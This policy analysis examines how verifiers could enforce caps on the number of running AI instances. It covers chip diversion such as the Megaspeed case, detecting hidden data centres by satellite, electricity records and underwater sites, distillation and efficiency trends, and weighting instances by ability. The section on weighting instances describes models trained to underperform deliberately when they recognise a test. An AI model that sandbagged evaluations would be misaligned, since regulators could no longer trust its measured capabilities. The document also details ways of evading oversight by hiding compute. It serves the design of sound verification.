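American officials suspect that some of the chips may have gone to China. According to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the investigation.

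The public evidence on whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China remains inconclusive. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* reports that Nvidia's own review, in December 2025, found no evidence of diversion, and that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, so they need a licence for American goods and will normally be refused one. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had occurred. Prosecutors had not charged Megaspeed by then, and AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Singapore's investigation was continuing.

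Investigators have therefore not publicly established where all the chips are, despite two years of work and access to the seller's records and the buyer's premises. Prosecutors may well know more than they have published. But a verifier would have to reach conclusions that other governments could accept, and for many companies at once.

In this case, a count would also depend heavily on what happened to the chips. If Alibaba used chips in Malaysia, inspectors could still visit them, and the new American rule on rented chips may require the data centre to identify its customers. If someone moved the chips to China, they could be running anywhere, and no one outside would know for whom. The blacklisting makes it harder for Megaspeed to buy more chips but does not help find those it already has.

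Other cases suggest that diversion is common enough to matter. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* reports that American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations, over semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* covers another case, involving 917 smuggled servers. If each held eight chips, they could run about 275,000 illustrative instances. We can't tell from detected cases how many chips smugglers have moved undetected.

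### Looking for the buildings

If chips are missing, the verifier can look for the buildings that house them. Satellites suit this search because they don't need the host country's permission. They can't see inside a building, so analysts look for cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, with tall cooling towers or large chillers outside. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building would stand out.

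Smaller sites lose this feature. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description with the illustrative rate of 37.5 instances per chip.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | Similar-looking sites | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Other data centres, cryptocurrency mines, factories | 375,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 37,500 |
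| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Millions of commercial buildings | 3,750 |

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit comes mainly from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to set a firm limit. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a better-funded search might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already do so.

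Even a visible data centre may be hard to recognise as an undeclared AI site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. From this they estimate that roughly 1,325 to 30,000 are above 1 megawatt. The lower bound should be 335, because there may be only that many above 10 megawatts. The 2023 estimate probably also missed many corporate and Chinese data centres, and operators have built many more since. Inspectors could plausibly visit a thousand large sites, but visiting tens of thousands would be much harder.

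A verifier can also search electricity records for data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings draw less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories and paper mills also run around the clock. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. At 100 kilowatts, refrigerated warehouses and telephone exchanges have a similar pattern. The verifier also needs the electricity companies' cooperation, and an operator with its own generators may not appear in their records.

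Combining overhead images with data on electricity use narrows the search, because a building that looks ordinary may use far more electricity than its appearance would explain. Low-flying aircraft can add detail, but only about the outside of a building, and a state can close its airspace to them. Infrared images show heat, but small sites give off no more of it than many ordinary businesses.

### Where enforcement breaks down

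Koopmanschap and Barten call the level of computing at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: monitoring chips at known sites, keeping new chips out of unknown ones, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. As the computing needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips fails first. Sites that no one tries to conceal remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 cannot be ruled out, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

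For the illustrative operator, that means a concealed site could run between 375,000 and 3.75 million instances. Koopmanschap and Barten convert power to computing using H100 figures, but newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so a building that stays under 10 megawatts can run more instances with each generation of chips.

A breaking point makes the most sense for training. If a dangerous training run needs 100,000 closely connected chips, a verifier can tolerate missing a site of 1,000. Missing a site that size is already a problem for proposals to control smaller amounts. Aguirre's reporting threshold corresponds to about 1,000 H100s, and the strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten list would monitor anything above 16.

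A cap on instances has no such minimum, because the instances at separate sites add up. If an agreement could tolerate 100,000 hidden instances, an operator would need only about 2,700 chips to exceed that number. Those chips would fit in one 2.7-megawatt building or 27 containers. With 10,000 chips in 100 containers, the operator could run as many instances as a single site just large enough for satellites to detect.

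Satellites can therefore limit the size of each hidden site but not the total number of hidden instances. Only the number of missing chips limits the total, so a verifier counting instances depends much more on sales records and inventories than a verifier looking for a training run. Staying hidden would still raise the operator's costs, since it would have to spread its chips among small sites instead of building one efficient data centre.

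### Underground and underwater sites

An operator can also hide a data centre from satellites by putting it underground, in a mine or an excavated chamber. The site could use its own generators, and the operator could disguise the construction as mining or civil engineering. Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, but they have to be close to the site, and an operator could dampen the vibrations. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the sensors more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching.

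Underwater data centres exist, though none publicly confirmed is near the scale of a frontier AI cluster. The Chinese company Highlander operates a few modules off Hainan, and Microsoft tested a sealed capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. In September 2026, Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could use such sites to hide a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. They concluded that it could, but that it would be more likely to use an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

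Existing undersea cables could easily supply the 150 to 200 megawatts the seabed site would need, and the sea would cool it. Repairs would be much harder, because technicians can't easily replace a faulty connection inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. The operator would need to install many spare parts and links in advance, and would still lose time.

A finished underwater site would also be hard to detect. Teague and colleagues calculate that a current of more than about 0.17 metres a second would keep surface warming below 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. The hum of the electrical equipment would carry about 5 to 20 kilometres, so the verifier would probably have to put microphones inside the host country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make a similar hum. A small underwater vehicle with sonar could confirm what was there, but the host country would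 probably notice it.

Construction would be much easier to see. Only about 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay cables for that much power. Analysts can track these ships by their radio transponders and by satellite radar, which also detects ships that have switched their transponders off. The shipyards that could build the capsules are also few and well known. But analysts would have to be watching during construction, and an operator could finish the work before an agreement begins or pass it off as a commercial project.

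The finding probably understates how suitable the seabed is for inference. Microsoft's undersea capsule lost less than 1% of its servers in two years, about an eighth of the usual rate on land, although it contained no GPUs. An operator running separate streams could leave broken servers switched off. A one-megawatt capsule of 1,000 H100s could run 37,500 illustrative instances. But the operator would need special ships and shipyards, while a container on an industrial estate would do the same work and attract less attention.

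### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence can reveal what cameras and meters miss. States have used all three before, but Baker and colleagues rate their effectiveness as unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on how well staff can lie. Intelligence agencies can act without the other side's consent, but they may be unable to share their sources, so other countries would have to take their conclusions on trust.

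According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act in 2026 and sent it to the House. The bill would pay informants 10% to 30% of the resulting fine if their information leads to a successful case. The Commerce Department would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and employers could not dismiss or harass an employee who lawfully reported a violation. The bill could help against smugglers who operate in the United States or want access to its market, but American law could not stop a government that runs a secret site on its own territory from imprisoning an informant.

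Small inference sites also weaken these methods because each report exposes less of the operation. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden site has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 200 people work at one large site, there is an 87% chance that at least one reports it, which exposes the whole operation. If the same 200 people work at 40 sites with five people each, the chance of at least one report is still 87%, but each site has only a 5% chance of being exposed. On average, the verifier would learn about two of the 40 sites that year.

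The verifier would then know that the operator was cheating, which might be enough to trigger sanctions, but it would have little idea how many instances were running. The operator could also staff the small sites with people who believed they were maintaining ordinary servers. Its main weakness would be the central staff who buy the chips, update the models and distribute the work. They would know about most of the sites, so interviewers and intelligence agencies would do best to concentrate on them. At most companies, they would also be among the best paid and most trusted employees.

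### Would controlling new chips solve the problem?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if states tracked every new chip from the factory, no more chips could reach undeclared sites. The verifier would then have to search only for chips hidden before the agreement began. Those chips would gradually fail, and the rest would matter less as newer chips outperformed them. New chips could also require licences that expire, so any that went missing would soon stop working.

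This is a reason to start tracking chips early, because every chip sold before then may add to the hidden stock. It also makes the search easier, since investigators could keep working through old sales records while the number of possible hiding places stayed fixed.

The reply depends on every country that makes advanced chips, including China, admitting inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The reply also depends on secret chip factories remaining impractical, which they expect for the next few years but not indefinitely. Inspectors would also have to prevent thefts in transit. Stealing enough chips for a large training run would be hard to conceal, but a few thousand would be enough to run 100,000 instances.

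Even if all these conditions held, the number of hidden instances might not fall. Suppose an operator had hidden 100,000 chips, 10% of them failed each year, and algorithms improved at the 2.5-fold annual rate Aguirre cites. After three years, about 73,000 chips would remain, but they could run about 43 million instances as capable as the original 3.75 million. Under a fixed cap on instances of a given ability, the hidden chips would become more dangerous. If the concern was the balance between two countries, this growth would matter less, because declared fleets would gain from the same improvements and could also add new chips.

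Tracking only specialised AI chips could miss some instances, because small models can already run on consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised chips and leave the other hardware for later research.

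## Distilled models and other ways to run more instances on the same chips

An operator can exceed a cap on instances without hidden chips. The number of instances a fleet of chips can run depends on how much arithmetic each token takes, and developers keep finding ways to reduce that arithmetic. A verifier could know where every chip was and still miss a tenfold rise in the number of instances.

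### How developers make tokens cheaper

Distillation trains a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). In the simplest version, the teacher answers questions or works through whole tasks, and the student trains on the results. In another version, the student does the work and the teacher scores each token. The student has fewer parameters, so it needs less arithmetic per token. Epoch AI's 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

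Lower-precision arithmetic, or quantisation, stores the weights as shorter numbers. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers and 50 gigabytes in 4-bit numbers. Each token still takes the same number of operations, but chips that support the shorter format do them faster and read fewer bytes from memory. Quantisation reduces accuracy, usually only slightly at 8 bits.

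Mixture-of-experts models use sparse activation, which runs only part of the model for each token. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open Chinese model, has 122 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion of them per token. All 122 billion still have to be in memory, so the method reduces computation but not memory use. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared open models by what it cost to run them on a set of test questions. Sparse models gave the best scores for the money at moderate and high cost, while ordinary dense models did better at low cost. They caution that the sparse models were often newer and may have had other advantages.

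### The illustrative operator with a smaller model

Suppose the illustrative operator replaces its model with one that has 10 billion active parameters, a tenth as many. Each token now takes 2 × 10^10 FLOP. At the same 30% utilisation and 40 tokens a second, the 100,000 chips run 37.5 million instances instead of 3.75 million, or 375 per chip. They still do 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so chip counts, operation counts and power readings would all be about the same as before.

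Memory would often prevent the full tenfold gain. Dividing an H100's 80 gigabytes among 375 streams leaves about 210 megabytes for each, before subtracting the memory the weights use. That is enough for short conversations but probably not for coding agents with 100,000 tokens of text, even though small models usually need smaller caches.

Where memory allows the gain, a limit on compute is no longer a good guide to the number of instances. Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, if applied to the arithmetic actually performed, would permit 125 million of the small instances instead of 12.5 million. The margins of error in the other checks grow in the same way. An unexplained 5% of the operator's capacity could hold 6.25 million hidden instances. Hiding 100,000 would take about 270 chips instead of 2,700, so the enforcement breaking point would also be ten times lower. A verifier who assumed full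 utilisation, slow streams and this small model would calculate a ceiling of 250 million instances for a fleet that used to run 3.75 million.

Small models can also run on hardware that no register covers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that consumer graphics cards can run models as good as the best of a year earlier. The underlying analysis, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, puts the lag at 6 to 12 months for a single gaming card costing under $2,500. It notes that the real lag may be longer because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks. It treats models of up to 40 billion parameters as small enough for such a card. A dense model with 10 billion parameters fits easily, but Qwen3.5-122B-A10B does not.

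If a gaming card did a tenth of the arithmetic of an H100, it could run about 37 of the small instances. An operator could then match the original 3.75 million instances with 100,000 cards for $250 million, compared with $3 billion for 100,000 H100s. The cards would still need space and power, so a large collection would leave traces, but an operator could spread a few thousand cards across many ordinary offices.

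The operator's log can also stay truthful. If the operator declares the new model, every sampled entry will match when the verifier re-runs it, because the small model did produce that output. An operator that declared the large model but ran the small one would fail this check. A verifier could count the 37.5 million streams in the log, but one who checked only that the entries were genuine and accounted for the chips' work would find nothing wrong. Even under a cap on streams, an operator that had complied for years could exceed the cap tenfold as soon as it loaded different weights.

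### How fast the compute requirement falls

The tenfold example assumes that a small model can do the same work as the large one. How soon that becomes true depends on how quickly software improves, which researchers have mostly measured for training.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability. They used families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained in a consistent way, to estimate how ability rises with training compute, and then how much less compute newer models needed to reach a given level. Their central estimate is that the compute needed falls sixfold each year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of family. Two families imply a four- to fivefold fall and the third implies a twentyfold fall, and Ho and colleagues could not explain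 the difference.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), came out the same month with much higher estimates. For each level of ability, it fits a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with the least training compute. On the median line, the compute needed falls sixteenfold a year, and on an average weighted by the writer's judgement it falls sixtyfold. MIRI expected a fall of about twentyfold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Commenters objected that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, and that newer models reach high scores partly by reasoning at length when they run, which adds nothing to their training compute.

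Epoch AI reviewed published estimates and found that they range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. It attributes much of the gain to better training data, including text written by larger models, and so partly to distillation.

None of these figures can be used directly to count instances, because a model that is cheap to train isn't necessarily cheap to run. Gundlach and colleagues, whose evidence is more relevant, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. After they removed the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, the remaining decline was about threefold a year. The price fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell 31-fold a year for the best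 group of models and 1.7-fold for the weakest.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined that estimate with three others based on training and got 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The training figures may also be closer to this than they appear. Gundlach and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the compute needed to run a model grows with the square root of its training compute. By that rule, Ho and colleagues' sixfold fall in training compute would mean only about a 2.4-fold fall in the compute needed to run an equally able model.

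*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) reports the fastest rate. It found that the number of parameters needed for a given benchmark score halves every 3.3 months, or falls about twelvefold a year. The table applies these rates to the illustrative fleet, starting from 3.75 million instances.

| Annual fall in compute for the same work | Time until it has fallen tenfold | Equally able instances after two years |
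|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (low end of Tadepalli's range) | 5.5 years | 8.7 million |
| 2.5-fold (Tadepalli's combined estimate) | 2.5 years | 24 million |
| 3-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1 years | 34 million |
| 7.5-fold (high end of Tadepalli's range) | 1.1 years | 210 million |
| 12-fold (*Densing Law of LLMs*) | 11 months | 580 million |

The last column is probably too high in the lower rows, where memory would become the limit. Some of the gain may also come from models that need fewer tokens to finish a task. Each stream would then get more done while the number of streams stayed the same, so a count of instances would not reflect that part of the gain.

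### What small models lose

Benchmark scores can overstate how well a small model replaces a large one. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Across 100 open models, newer ones did no better than older ones of the same size. Li argues that developers can compress reasoning into fewer parameters, but that a model has to store each arbitrary fact somewhere. In sparse models, the total number of parameters predicted scores better than the number of active parameters, so a model like Qwen3.5-122B-A10B should answer more of these questions correctly than a dense model that takes as much compute to run. The lost facts may matter little for agents that can search the internet.

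Long tasks are a bigger problem for small models. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) deals with small models that reason well on single questions but do poorly when they have to act over many steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two reasons why distillation does not easily fix this. First, a small student may learn less from a frontier model's elaborate reasoning than from a weaker teacher's shorter reasoning. Second, when a student has trained only on its teacher's text, its departures from that text build up over a long run.

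Experiments show what this looks like:

- In examples from *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026), distilled students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters kept repeating nearly identical searches. One had recognised that its first search had failed.
- *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter student ran out of turns almost as often as its 9-billion-parameter teacher, which did so in 36% to 57% of attempts in three simulated environments. Students of an improved teacher did so about half as often.
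- In *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (2026), an ordinary distilled student completed 43% of simulated household tasks. A method that taught it to make better use of the software around it raised this to 57%.
- *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) trained larger students, including Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on recordings of a stronger model doing long tasks on a computer's command line. Their scores rose by 13 to 15 percentage points. With about 3,000 recordings the score reached 61%, and there was no sign of the gains levelling off.

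The weakest results come from models well below 10 billion parameters, and the last study suggests that a model as large as the one in the reworked case can recover much of the lost performance. But all of these results were measured on benchmarks, with tasks much shorter than a week of work.

Small differences in reliability matter more as tasks get longer. Suppose that the large model gets each step right 99% of the time and the small one 97%, and that one mistake ruins a task. On tasks of 50 steps, the large model succeeds 61% of the time and the small one 22%, so ten times as many small instances would still complete about 3.6 times as many tasks. On tasks of 200 steps, the success rates are 13% and 0.2%, and the large instances would complete about six times as many tasks even though there are ten times as many small ones. Whether 37.5 million small instances can do more work than 3.75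 million large ones depends on how long the tasks are.

### Fewer instances that think longer

An operator can also run fewer instances on the same chips, each using more compute. With a model of 10^12 active parameters, ten times the original size, the illustrative fleet would run only 375,000 instances. Or the operator could keep its model and run 375,000 streams at 400 tokens a second, so that each could do ten times as much thinking in the same time. This would require small batches, which would lower utilisation, so the true number would be smaller. In either case, a verifier would see the count fall by 90% or more, although the chips would be as busy as before or nearly so, and each instance might be able to do things the old ones could not.

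Longer thinking has become a major source of AI progress. Epoch AI's index of the best models' capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Part of that difference comes from how developers train reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending on running the models. They estimate that running a frontier model on a benchmark becomes 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even though the price of reaching any given score falls. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles.

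More copies can't always make up for less ability. Tadepalli illustrates this with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than he does. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, some tasks are beyond AI and people have to do them. Even with unlimited copies, research output cannot exceed

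output of the human researchers alone × (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − s))

Here a is the share of tasks that AI can do, and s measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for s, AI that can do half of the tasks raises output at most about sixfold, however many copies run. If it can do 80% of the tasks, the limit is about 62-fold. An operator could go from half to 80% without adding an instance.

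The size of the effect depends heavily on s, which Tadepalli takes from models of the wider economy. If s were zero, the two limits would be twofold and fivefold, but the direction of the effect would be the same. The effect matters most if governments fear a breakthrough by a few very capable systems more than the replacement of millions of workers.

### Weighting instances by ability

A cap could account for both errors by giving each model a weight and limiting the weighted total. One strong instance might then count as much as dozens of weak ones.

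The choice of scale would be contentious. Ho and colleagues score GPT-5 at 2.65 and GPT-4o mini, a much smaller and older model, at 1.66. If weights were proportional to these scores, one GPT-5 instance would equal 1.6 instances of GPT-4o mini. But the scale's zero point is arbitrary, so this ratio is too. They also convert scores into the length of task a model can complete, and by that measure one GPT-5 instance equals 39 of GPT-4o mini. An operator with a million GPT-5 instances and ten million of GPT-4o mini would declare the equivalent of 7.3 million GPT-5 instances under the first rule and 1.3 million under the second. A single score also leaves out specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on coding than their overall ability predicted, and worse on a test involving images.

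The verifier would have to show that the model it tested is the one the actor is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a trusted execution environment and checking that the code and weights match those in use. They also warn that the science of testing models is at an early stage. Li cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave responses that did not match the original weights.

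The verifier would need to test the whole system as the operator uses it, not just match the weights, because the surrounding software and the time allowed for thinking also affect what an agent can do. The verifier would also need to repeat the test whenever the operator changed something important.

Operators would want low scores, which are easy to produce on purpose. A developer could train its model to underperform when it recognises a test, or test it with poor software and little time to think. A test shows that a model can do at least what it did, but a cap has to be based on the most it can do. Li found that models can also underperform unintentionally. Safety training makes some models refuse questions they could answer, which can hide tens of percentage points of what they know. Verifiers could make deliberate underperformance harder by drawing test tasks from the operator's logs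 and comparing the results with the logged work. A developer could still hide an ability that its declared work never uses.

### Lowering the compute limit over time

Aguirre would keep a cap on compute and let an international agency lower it as algorithms improve. A verifier would still mainly have to check chips, which is easier than checking what models can do. The hard part is deciding how much to lower the cap.

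If the agency followed Tadepalli's combined estimate and cut the limit 2.5-fold a year, the illustrative operator could use only about 6,300 of its 100,000 chips after three years. If efficiency improved 7.5-fold a year, the operator could run nine times as many equally capable instances as intended after two years. If it improved 1.5-fold a year, the operator could run only about a third of the intended number over the same period. The agency would have to revise its schedule regularly, and companies that had already paid for the chips would contest every cut.

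Operators would have a reason to keep efficiency gains secret. The agency could track open models, as Gundlach and colleagues do, but these trail the best closed models by a few months to a year. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a one-year delay would leave the limit three times too high.

Distillation also complicates limits on training. *Keep the Future Human* counts the compute used to train the teacher towards the student's total, so a small model distilled from one that exceeded the limit would be illegal too. To enforce this, a verifier would need to know where the student's training data came from. Li mentions a method that identifies distilled sparse models from the way they route tokens, with over 94% accuracy, but a treaty would need a method that also works for dense models.

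Tadepalli proposes capping efficiency progress to slow AI development. In the model, holding progress about 6% below the central estimate would prevent AI research from accelerating indefinitely on fixed compute. The cap would also slow growth in the number of instances per chip. But a more efficient training method may exist only as code and a few researchers' knowledge, so a verifier would have even less to inspect than when counting instances.

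### Restricting which models may run

An agreement could instead name the models that operators may run, or set a minimum model size. If the illustrative operator could use only models with at least 100 billion active parameters, its chips could run at most 25 million instances, down from 250 million. The rule would waste electricity, because jobs simple enough for a small model would take ten times as much arithmetic.

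The verifier would need every server to attest to the weights it had loaded, or would have to re-run samples of every operator's work. Developers often adapt their models, and each new version would need approval. A model could also underperform to pass the approval test, just as it could to get a low weight.

Aguirre's proposed safety tiers restrict models by ability instead of size. A model that is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence would need a national authority to approve its safety plan before training. Autonomy here includes multi-step work that a model "can easily be made to perform". This matters because, in the experiments on long tasks, training on a few thousand recordings of a stronger model at work raised the scores of existing models by 13 points or more. A small model that was too unreliable for long tasks when the authority tested it could therefore become much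 better after modest extra training. Attested servers would reveal the new weights, but a gaming card running a downloaded copy would not.
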